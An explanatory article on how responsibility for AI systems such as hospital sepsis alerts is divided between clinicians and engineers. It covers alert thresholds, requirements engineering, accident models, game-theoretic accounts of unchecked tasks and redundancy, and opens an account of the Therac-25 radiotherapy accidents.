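# Splitting responsibility for an AI system between domain experts and engineers

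## What is divided, and between whom

Many AI systems have two kinds of owner. A *domain expert*, such as a nurse, physician, pilot or biologist, knows the task the system serves and the consequences of its errors. An *engineer*, which here includes a data scientist, builds, tests or maintains the model or the software around it. When each is responsible for part of the same system, they have *shared ownership* of it. A *handoff* is a transfer of work, findings or duties from one to the other.

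Sepsis alerts in hospitals are a typical case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment, so hospitals run models that read patients' records and warn staff when the risk looks high. The data scientists who maintain such a model know how often it errs, but not what a night nurse with six other patients does with an alert, or what a four-hour delay does to a patient the model missed. The nurse knows those things but cannot tell whether last month's software update changed the scores. Some failures are visible only to someone with both kinds of knowledge, and often nobody has both.

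### What each party knows

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that set out to predict which heart patients on the wards would die or receive a transplant. While exploring the data, the team realised that every transplant recipient had first joined a waiting list. Predicting transplants would have given clinicians information they already had, so the team changed the target to death or joining the list. People who work on a cardiac ward know about the waiting list, but the calculations alone would not have exposed the mistake. The model would probably have scored better with the original target, because a place on the list strongly predicts a transplant.

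Engineers' knowledge can matter just as much. A blood pressure reading in the same hospital's records may have two timestamps, one for when someone took it and one for when it entered the record. The first shows more accurately when the patient had that blood pressure, but a live model can't use the reading until the second. If engineers built a model using the first, it would perform better in testing than it could on the ward.

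The word "engineer" covers several jobs. Some engineers train models. *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (2026) describes others who fit a model into a larger system, run the pipelines that feed it, or check the whole system for safety and reliability, and who need not have trained a model from scratch. These roles overlap in the semiconductor teams described in *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), so an instruction to "ask the engineers" can be ambiguous.

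Domain expertise and engineering each take years to learn, and few people train in both. Of 600 physicians who answered the survey in *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, 21% had received specialised AI training. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical informatics in UK ophthalmology training*, 76% of 71 respondents rated their own knowledge of AI as basic or nil, and more than half said their training region offered no teaching in it. The United States certifies physicians who bridge the two fields in a subspecialty called clinical informatics. AMIA, its professional association, counts 2,501 of them, while ABIM (2026), the certifying board for internal medicine, counts 301,534 physicians in that branch alone. The UK, Canada and Brazil have no equivalent board certification, according to *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists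 risk falling behind*.

The Toronto hospital first asked clinicians who wanted a model to fill in a form describing the problem. They often knew too little about machine learning to complete it usefully, so a data scientist now fills it in with them.

In weather forecasting, by contrast, the same person can be both a domain expert and an AI practitioner. Eight of the 18 forecasters and meteorologists interviewed for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) were also AI practitioners, though an interview sample cannot show how common such people are.

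### The decisions in a system's life

Yan and colleagues follow a model from the choice of problem to the model's retirement. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) names who should be accountable at each stage when AI interprets heart tests. The table draws on both.

| Decision | Needed from the domain expert | Needed from the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | Which problem matters, and what staff would do differently after a warning | Whether the records hold enough to predict it in time |
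| Data and labels | What an entry means in practice; whether the label "sepsis" matches the illness | Where data come from, what is missing, what a live model can see |
| Measure of success | Which change for patients would count as an improvement | Which statistics track that change, and how reliably |
| Threshold for an alert | The cost of a miss and of a false alarm; how many alerts staff can answer | Catches, misses and false alarms at each candidate threshold |
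| Fit with daily work | Who receives the alert, when, and what they do next | How and how fast the software can deliver it |
| Monitoring | Changes in patients or practice; harm on the ward | Changes in inputs, scores and error rates |
| Updates | Whether the new version's errors are tolerable | What changed, test results, a way back to the old version |
| Withdrawal | Whether care is safer without the system, and what replaces it | Whether a repair is possible; how to switch it off cleanly |

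A model can be excellent and still be useless if the team chooses the wrong problem. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, imagine a model that warns that an intensive care patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. Even if it were nearly always right, staff could do nothing with the warning, because the patient looks well, they already record vital signs every hour, and nobody would step up breathing support on a forecast alone. The paper's six-question checklist for choosing a problem includes whether the team can state the decision and its measure of success in one sentence, and whether an alert would prompt staff to do anything they would not have done anyway.

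Practice is least developed for monitoring after launch. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of the field and found consistent advice to monitor systems after launch, but little agreement on how to do it, how bad the figures must get before someone acts, or what that person should then do. Ngwu proposes a named clinical owner and an oversight body with the power to restrict, pause or withdraw the system. Whoever holds that power needs to see the monitoring data to use it well.

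### The threshold, worked through

In a hypothetical hospital, 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A model gives each patient a risk score, and staff receive an alert when the score is above a *threshold*, which somebody has to set.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients caught, of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms, among the other 980 | 98 | 29 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
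| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 29% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of septic patients whom the model flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Even at a specificity of 90%, the model raises 98 false alarms among 980 patients without sepsis, about six for every septic patient it catches.

An engineer can produce this table but has no grounds for choosing a column. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches four more septic patients and adds 69 false alarms, or about 17 for each extra patient. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a false alarm leads to on the ward, which may be a glance at a chart, or a blood test, antibiotics and a doctor called away from someone else. A clinician can judge that, but needs the engineer's figures first, because raising an alert for every patient would satisfy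 a request to "catch as many as possible".

Statisticians get at the price by asking how high a patient's risk must be before acting is worthwhile. Someone who would act at a risk of 5% is treating a missed disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains. At 10% the ratio is nine, by the same reasoning in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*. Dividing the false alarms by this ratio and subtracting them from the catches gives a simple form of what statisticians call *net benefit*. At a ratio of 19, the lower threshold comes out slightly ahead:

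- lower threshold: 16 − 98/19 ≈ 10.8
- higher threshold: 12 − 29/19 ≈ 10.5

At a ratio of nine, the lower threshold drops to about 5.1 and the higher one is better, at 8.8. So two sensible clinicians, one who would act at 5% and one at 10%, should want different settings on the same model.

The calculation counts the hundredth false alarm as no worse than the first, but staff who receive too many stop responding, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. It also leaves out beds and staffing, which *Progress in sepsis prediction models* treats as part of choosing the threshold. Patients may weigh a missed case differently from their doctors, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends settling the threshold beforehand with both clinical experts and patient groups. A clinician's "5%" translates into a setting on the model only if about five in 100 of the patients it scores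 at 5% fall ill, which is again the engineer's job to check.

The Toronto programme shows the clinical team a table of this kind. In an illustration from Yan and colleagues, an alert about a patient's risk of dying might lead to a palliative care consultation. One threshold produces about seven alerts a month and finds 19% of the cases; another produces about 49 and finds 75%. If every alert goes straight to scarce specialists, the team may prefer seven. If the ward team screens the alerts first, 49 may be manageable, but the screening takes up the ward team's time.

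Any setting can become wrong through *drift*, a change in patients, users, data or practice that alters a model's performance although the model itself is unchanged. Suppose the invented hospital begins sending its sickest patients elsewhere, and only 10 in 1,000 now develop sepsis. If sensitivity and specificity hold steady, the lower threshold catches eight patients and raises 99 false alarms, and the share of alerts that are correct falls from 14% to about 7%. An engineer who watches only sensitivity and specificity would miss this change, and the nurses are likely to notice it first. Ngwu describes the same effect when a threshold from a specialist referral hospital is used in primary care, where fewer patients have the disease.

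A monitoring program may also count a successful sepsis alert as a false alarm, because if a nurse responds and early treatment stops the patient from deteriorating, the record shows an alert with no sepsis after it. Yan and colleagues call this problem an open research question. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of drift by Vela and colleagues, who found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations came from several domains, so the figure doesn't estimate how common drift is in medical tools specifically.

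### Three senses of responsibility

People may give different answers about who is responsible for the sepsis alert without disagreeing, because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who lost his ship. The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces the passage, in which the captain holds the winter storms responsible, the courts find him criminally and civilly responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

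Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, carry Hart's distinctions over to AI. Apart from simply being a cause of something, a person can be responsible in these ways:

- *Having the task*: a job or duty attaches to the person's role, such as checking the model's error rates each month.
- *Having to answer for it*: others may fairly demand an explanation and blame the person. Porter and colleagues allow this only if the person helped to cause the outcome, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or a standard of care.
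- *Being legally liable*: the person or organisation faces punishment or has to pay compensation.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, show how one person can be responsible for a task and another blamed when it goes wrong. They were developing a tool that classes diabetic patients as at high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. They mapped the people and organisations involved, with their tasks, and asked what would follow if someone did a task badly, late or not at all. They found that nobody had the task of checking the general-purpose software the model depended on. Where the developer's work might fall short, for instance through gaps in the training data, the safeguard was often the clinician, who would talk to the patient and rely on clinical judgement, which lengthens the consultation. A developer could therefore neglect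 the data while the clinician takes the blame for the wrong diagnosis, a position that the literature calls a "liability sink". The tool's own makers did this analysis on paper and considered harms that had not happened, so it shows where the risk lies but not how large it is.

Porter and colleagues also say that a task should be clear, suited to its setting, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. For example, a nurse who must "verify every alert" but has no way to see why the model raised it lacks the support needed to do the task.

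### How organisations arrange the split

In the simplest arrangement, experts commission a model and engineers build it. At the Toronto hospital, a "clinical champion" brings a problem and commits time to it, and a steering group from several disciplines advises. The finished model then goes through a *silent trial*, making live predictions that no user sees, until the clinical team judges it good enough to use. The handoffs are few and easy to identify, so each one matters a lot.

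In a mixed team, domain experts and engineers both work on the system throughout. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for clinical and technical experts who work together and are "not merely co-listed on a grant application".

Many hospitals buy their models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Among those that used predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records, 68% had models from other vendors and 55% had developed some themselves, so many hospitals used more than one source. When a hospital buys a model, the engineers mostly work for the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system, and the domain experts for the *deployer*, the one that puts it to use. Ngwu expects the vendor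 to supply documentation and updates, while the hospital decides whether to authorise the system and keeps its own record of the version in use. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) likens buying machine learning to buying a continuing service, because developer and user have to keep exchanging information after delivery. A contract that treats the model as a one-off purchase may leave neither side responsible for monitoring.

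Developers of general-purpose AI also bring in outside domain experts for *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm before others do. Biologists, for example, try to extract dangerous instructions from a model. These testers report to the developer, and the developer makes the *release decision*, so the people best able to judge how serious a finding is may have no say in what happens next. They may also need help with the technology. The domain experts in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) struggled to help design evaluation criteria because they had a limited grasp of AI concepts.

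Some domain experts have recently built software without a human engineer. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* (Wang, Beaudry and colleagues, 2026) describes a physicist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York with no web development experience. In about 13 hours, the physicist replaced the department's software for tracking radioactive implants by giving an AI coding agent about 115 plain-language instructions. The physicist approved each plan and tested each feature by hand, but wrote no code. Five colleagues rated the usability of both systems, and the median score was 32.5 out of 100 for the old system and 95 for the new one.

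That does not address hidden faults, which are the main concern of *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026). The paper argues that clinicians who deploy code they have not read cannot explain it, foresee how it will fail or reliably change it. Its proposal, still untested in practice, would require a named clinical owner and a named engineering owner for any tool that handles identifiable patient data. It would also leave the coding to engineers where clinicians may act on the output without checking it. The implant software records which patient is to receive which batch, so it would need an engineering owner after all.

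## Theory: how a fault can belong to neither owner

A system can fail even when both of its owners do their parts properly. Software researchers, accident analysts and game theorists have all tried to explain how this happens, and their explanations imply different remedies.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out what it means for a program to do what its customer wanted. Their fullest statement is "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), and Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) sets out the same logic with worked examples. Jackson separates the machine, which is the computer and its software, from the environment, the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects. Customers care about the environment. Someone who orders a control system for a lift wants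 the car to come when called and doesn't care what is in the computer's memory.

Three terms come out of this:

- A *requirement* is what must be true in the world for the system to count as working, such as "septic patients receive treatment in time".
- A *specification* is what the software itself must do, in terms of its inputs and outputs.
- A *domain assumption* is a belief about the world that must hold if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement.

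A requirement and a specification both express wishes. A domain assumption describes the world "as it would be without or in spite of the machine", in the wording of the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from the 1997 paper. The rule that connects them is short:

domain assumptions, specification ⊢ requirement

The symbol ⊢ means that the requirement must follow from the other two, with no further knowledge of the world. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the formula to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

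Jackson's lift example shows how this can happen. The computer can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. Now suppose that wear lengthens the coast to 12 inches. The software still cuts the motor as specified, but the car stops 3.75 inches too high. A programmer who tests the software against its specification will find nothing wrong.

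The same thing can happen on a hospital ward. A sepsis alert might be specified to notify the nurse within a minute of the score passing the threshold. Its engineers assume that vital signs reach the electronic record within 15 minutes of measurement, but nurses on the night shift write the readings on paper and type them in at the end of the round, two hours later. The software alerts within a minute of receiving the data, as specified, and the nurses complete the record by the end of the round, as hospital policy requires, yet the patient gets antibiotics two hours late. The nurses knew about the delay and the engineers knew that the model depended on prompt entry, but neither group knew both facts.

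If the assumptions and the specification together guarantee the requirement, and the requirement fails, then either an assumption is false or the software doesn't meet its specification. Once the engineers have shown that the software meets its specification, the fault must lie in an assumption, and checking assumptions may be nobody's job. Jackson says an advantage of specifications is that programmers can reason about software "without mentioning either the environment properties or the customer's requirement". This makes the work easier to divide, but a programmer who never has to think about the ward has no chance to notice a false assumption about it.

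Van Lamsweerde gives another example, a car handbrake, in *From Worlds to Machines*. The software releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to pull away. Air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day the software might release the brake when the driver doesn't want to move. Van Lamsweerde recommends supposing each doubtful assumption false and working back to the circumstances that would make it false. Domain experts then judge how likely and how serious those circumstances are. He also singles out assumptions about what people will do, which he calls expectations, because someone may have to make them true. For example, "A nurse will respond within half an hour" holds only if the ward has enough nurses.

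Finding the assumptions is harder than testing them. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that checking requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge. But experts often don't mention what everybody around them knows. A 1995 study by Daniel Berry, which the University of Waterloo summarises, found that a team also needs people ignorant of the field, because their "stupid questions" reveal the experts' unspoken assumptions. For example, an engineer who has never worked a night shift might well ask when the readings get typed in.

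The logic is hard to dispute, but its practical value is less certain. *The engineering roles of requirements and specification* objects that the model separates requirements from specifications without explaining how this helps anyone establish that a system is valid. Jackson concedes that there is no limit to the considerations bearing on any statement about the world, so no team can write them all down. After almost any failure, an investigator can name some assumption that turned out false, so the theory is easy to confirm in hindsight but offers little help in deciding beforehand which of a hundred assumptions deserves attention.

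### When the specification comes from data

Somebody wrote the rule that stops the lift, but a sepsis model's rule comes from training, for which engineers choose the data, the label and a measure of error. Nobody writes the rule down in a form that a clinician could compare with the requirement. The engineers can instead offer a statistical statement, for example that among patients like those in the test data, the model flags 80% of those with sepsis and 10% of the others.

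"Patients like those in the test data" is itself a domain assumption, and the data involve others. The engineers assume that patients labelled "sepsis" had the illness, and that every input will be available when the model makes a prediction. If a domain assumption is false, a hand-written system can meet its specification and still fail the requirement. In a learned system, a false assumption can also distort the specification. Suppose the label comes from billing codes, and doctors seldom enter the code for patients who recover quickly. The model will learn to miss those patients, but it will still do well in testing because the test labels come from the same codes.

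No one can deduce that a model with a known error rate will satisfy a requirement, either. At best they can work out how often it will. Van Lamsweerde notes that requirements of the form "in at least X% of cases" make the reasoning much more complicated, and that engineers have few methods for handling them. One complication is that staff may act on a larger share of alerts when there are fewer of them. In the hypothetical hospital from the previous section, the lower threshold catches 16 of 20 septic patients and produces 114 alerts, while the higher one catches 12 and produces 41. If staff act in time on 70% of alerts at the lower threshold, about 11.2 septic patients get prompt treatment. If they act in time on 95% at the higher threshold, 11.4 do, so slightly more patients are treated promptly even though the model catches fewer.

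The share of alerts that staff act on is a domain assumption, but it changes when an engineer changes the specification. Domain assumptions have to describe the world as it will be after the system is installed, and Jackson warns that a new system's effects on human habits are notoriously hard to predict. A response rate measured at one alert threshold may therefore be wrong for another, and neither owner can find the new rate without the other's help.

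### Boundary areas and overlap areas

Requirements logic describes a system at a single moment. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), that follows the system over time. It treats safety as a matter of control. People, organisations and programs act as controllers that keep a process within safe limits, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate, even if no part has broken. Traditional analysis instead looks for a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human mistake.

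STAMP uses the cybernetician Ross Ashby's idea that a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a working model of how it behaves. A nurse can observe and treat the patient but has no working model of the software, while an engineer understands the software and can change it but cannot see the patient. Neither meets all of Ashby's conditions for the whole system, so control depends heavily on the information that passes between them, and that information can mislead. An indicator light on a valve may show only that power reached the valve, when the operator needs to know whether it opened. Similarly, a log entry that reads "alert delivered" may mean only that a phone received the alert.

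Leveson draws on the French psychologist Jacques Leplat to describe the places where controllers meet. In a *boundary area*, two controllers' territories adjoin and it is unclear who is in charge, so neither may act because each thinks the other is acting. Leplat described a steelworks where a signal told transport workers the state of the blast furnace. The signal broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it.

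In an *overlap area*, two controllers act on the same thing, and their actions can conflict. Suppose the hypothetical hospital is running the lower threshold, which catches 16 septic patients, and everyone agrees there are too many false alarms. The engineers move to the higher threshold, expecting to catch 12. In the same week, the ward manager tells nurses to respond only when an alert repeats, which would also cut the 16 to 12 if a quarter of the true alerts never repeat. Either change alone would miss four of the 16 patients, which whoever made it may have judged acceptable. Together, the changes reduce the number caught to nine, a result that neither the engineers nor the manager chose.

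Leveson also cites Faverge's observation that such trouble may grow with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. On that view, buying a model is riskier than building one in-house, other things being equal, because a hospital's nurses and a vendor's engineers have no common manager. Under STAMP, the developer tells the customer which assumptions the safety analysis rests on, and the customer reports what happens in use. Without this exchange, one side can change while the other does not, which Leplat called asynchronous evolution. For example, the designers of early heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults and would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began implanting the devices in children, and the safety analysis needed redoing.

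The best quantitative evidence for this theory comes from Leplat's work in the steel industry, where 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where groups worked side by side, although these areas made up only a small part of the total activity. However, the work there may have been more dangerous anyway. The evidence for STAMP as a method is weaker. Leveson and colleagues, who devised it, informally tested it on several accidents and judged that it gave a fuller account than the official reports.

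The two categories can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Leveson lists under overlap a 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. A surveillance officer thought her duties stopped at the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area north of it thought she was covering that area too. By the definitions above, this looks more like a boundary area. For the owners of an AI system, finding out what each believes the other is doing matters more than choosing the label.

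### Why each owner may leave a check to the other

Confusion cannot explain every gap. In the steelworks, both departments knew about the signal, and either could presumably have had it repaired. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with this structure, in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits the whole group.

Suppose *n* people own a model, and any of them could run a monthly check of its error rates. The check takes time and effort worth *c* to whoever runs it, and it is worth *b* to every owner, where *b* is larger than *c*. One check is enough, and the owners decide without consulting each other. A sole owner would always run it, because *b* − *c* is positive. With several owners, each does best to run the check only if nobody else will.

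The game has stable outcomes in which exactly one owner checks, but the owners need some way to decide who. If they have none and all behave alike, each abstains with some probability *q*. This is stable only if checking and abstaining are equally attractive, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option.

- Checking pays *b* − *c* for certain.
- Abstaining pays *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 owners checks, so on average it pays *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).

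Setting these equal gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, and so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). Nobody runs the check when all *n* owners abstain, which has probability *q*^*n*. If the check costs a fifth of what it is worth to each owner, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2, the results are:

| Owners | Chance that each abstains | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
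| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

As the group grows, the last column climbs towards 20%, because each new owner leads the others to reduce their effort by more than the new owner adds. The owners don't gain from sharing either, since each gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as a sole owner. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, makes the general point that when a system's reliability depends on many people's efforts, each has a reason to shirk.

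These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Experiments agree better with the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group than with the prediction that the group fails more often. The formula also assumes that the owners are identical, and the corresponding equilibrium for different owners is strange. Suppose the effort of checking is a tenth of the benefit to a nurse and half of the benefit to an engineer. In equilibrium, the nurse abstains half the time and the engineer only a tenth of the time, so the person with more to gain checks less often. Real colleagues would probably settle on the nurse doing the check.

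That is also why naming an owner works here. Having one person check while the rest don't is already a stable outcome, so people only need to agree on who checks. Once everyone knows the check is the nurse's job, she can't count on anyone else to do it, so doing it herself is worth the effort.

### Checks that need both owners

Other checks need knowledge from both sides. Patients on steroids can have sepsis without a fever, so a hospital might want to know whether its model misses these cases. To find out, a clinician has to read the charts and decide who had sepsis, and an engineer has to recover the scores the model gave at the time, from whichever version was running.

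| | Engineer contributes | Engineer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician contributes** | Both gain *b* − *c* | Clinician loses *c*, engineer gets 0 |
| **Clinician does not** | Engineer loses *c*, clinician gets 0 | Both get 0 |

If the clinician thinks the engineer will contribute with probability *p*, contributing is worth *pb* − *c* to the clinician. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*, and the same is true for the engineer. Both contributing is stable if each expects the other to contribute, but so is neither contributing if each expects the other not to, because anyone who contributes alone loses *c*. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

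At *c*/*b* = 0.2, each party needs to be only a little more than 20% sure that the other will follow through. If reading the charts takes a week, the clinician's ratio might be 0.7, and the clinician must then be more than 70% sure that the engineer will follow through. One unanswered request last year could be enough to keep the clinician's confidence below that level. The two can then go for years without the answer, even though both want it and each correctly predicts what the other will do.

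Naming the clinician as the owner changes little, because the clinician still needs the engineer's half and the engineer's incentives are unchanged. Doing the work in sequence, with a visible handoff on a set date, helps more. If the clinician reviews the charts first and the engineer can see the finished result, the engineer gains *b* − *c* by contributing and nothing otherwise, and so will contribute. The clinician can foresee this and therefore has good reason to begin.

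Even that fails if the answer isn't worth the work to the engineer, as may be true of a vendor's engineer whose contract does not mention such requests. Someone then has to pay for the work or order it. An owner with authority over both people's time could do so, but that owner would be the common manager whose distance worried Faverge. The game also applies only when both parties know the check is worth making. In the night-shift example neither did, so better incentives alone would not have helped.

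### Whether two checkers beat one

Engineers rely heavily on backups, even though the volunteer's dilemma suggests that a second owner is a liability. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, imagines a car with two independent brake circuits that each fail one time in ten, so both fail together only one time in 100. By the same arithmetic, two reviewers who each independently miss 10% of faults let through only 1%.

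Scott Sagan, another political scientist, challenged this reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which examined calls for more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11. Unlike brake circuits, guards know they have colleagues and may slacken because of it, which Sagan calls social shirking. Suppose sharing the work raises each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 35%. Then about 12% of faults get past both, more than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss alone. Adding the second reviewer does harm only if shirking raises the miss rate above about 32% (the square root of 10%), more than triple the original rate.

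Sagan also warned that backups may not be independent. If 4% of faults leave no trace in the record that both reviewers read, both will miss those faults however hard they work. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults overall would then let through about 4.4%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. A third danger is that extra protection encourages people to take more risks. Sagan cites research finding that child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. A hospital would be making the same mistake if it cut back its observation rounds because it had a sepsis alert.

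Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that everything depends on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried a milder version in which each addition takes off 15% of whatever effectiveness is left. If any one guard can stop an attack and their failures are independent, the force as a whole performs like this:

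| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps, and the decline starts with the third. That is mildly reassuring for a system with two owners, though both columns use invented numbers. Bunn's main point is that there was no public data on the real numbers and that they could not be worked out from first principles. Adding guards might even make each one more reliable, since some guards had said they would run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Bunn proposed measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. A hospital could do something similar by planting known faults and comparing how many one reviewer finds with how many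 two find.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation of a guard force to test Sagan's three mechanisms and reported support for two of them. Because the simulation was built from Sagan's own hypotheses, the result shows that they are coherent, but not whether real guards behave that way. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan reports a more basic objection from George Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, because a single guard may not be able to perform the whole function.

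The objection applies with more force to a clinician and an engineer, who own a system together because they know different things. If either can catch a fault, and each lapses 10% of the time, 1% of faults get through. If catching a fault takes both of them, 19% get through (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A hospital that adds an engineer to a clinical review because "two pairs of eyes are better than one" assumes that either person can catch a fault, but faults like the late-typed readings take both.

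### Many hands

The conditions for blame in the previous section include being able to foresee the outcome and falling short of some duty. In the night-shift example, the nurses and the engineers both helped cause the delay, but neither group could have foreseen it from what they knew, and neither broke a rule. Nobody on the ward or in the engineering team seems to be to blame, even though the harm was avoidable.

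Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals on what they contributed and what they knew or should have known. He rejected the two usual approaches, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. The first may punish someone who had little to do with the decision, and the second holds no individual responsible.

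Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams and companies build programs out of parts that others have made, so many hands are normal. Nissenbaum added that people treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. One of her proposals was strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm a product does even if nobody can prove negligence. In the joint check described above, strict liability would raise the developer's *b* and might make a vendor's engineer willing to help, but it would not reveal which assumption was false.

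In 2022 Nissenbaum returned to the subject with A. Feder Cooper and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, and found that machine learning makes the old barriers harder to overcome. Models depend on datasets and software tools from many organisations, and developers can present a harmful error as part of the error rate that any statistical system has. An engineer may tell a nurse who reports a missed case that the model's sensitivity is 80%, so some misses are expected. That is true, but the engineer would give the same answer if the model had missed the case because readings were arriving two hours late.

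Leveson found that the more she learned about an accident, the harder it became to hold one person responsible. Investigators of the helicopter shootdown identified 130 factors, and the only person court-martialled was acquitted.

Thompson's later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017) shifts attention from the people who worked within an arrangement to those who set it up and oversee it. Whoever divided responsibility for the sepsis alert between the ward and the engineers may never have worked on the software or treated a patient, but could have asked whose job it was to find out when the readings were typed in.

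## Accident investigations of safety-critical software

The night-shift example is invented, but investigators have reconstructed real accidents in which each party knew something the other needed. Of the five described here, only the last involves machine learning. In the two space accidents, both parties were engineers by training, so "domain experts" there means the people who knew the flight, such as trajectory planners and navigators.

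### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, letters and government files.

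The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a relatively weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger hit a target that turned it into X-rays, and a filter evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam fired with the turntable in the electron position, it reached the patient with almost nothing to weaken it.

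An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent radiation overdoses. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which a single programmer had written over several years, partly from older routines. The company's 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded software errors and gave the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy as one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

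In March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed the settings as verified. When she started the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of 202 units, so she pressed the key to proceed. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He had been prescribed 180 rads, and he died five months later.

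One part of the program had read the operator's first entry and set up the beam for X-rays. It missed the correction, but another part read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. No check compared the two settings. This mismatch could happen only if the operator finished editing during the roughly eight seconds the software took to set the magnets. The dose monitor gave a low reading because the beam had overwhelmed it.

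The Tyler operator had little reason for alarm, having learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the manual didn't explain. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

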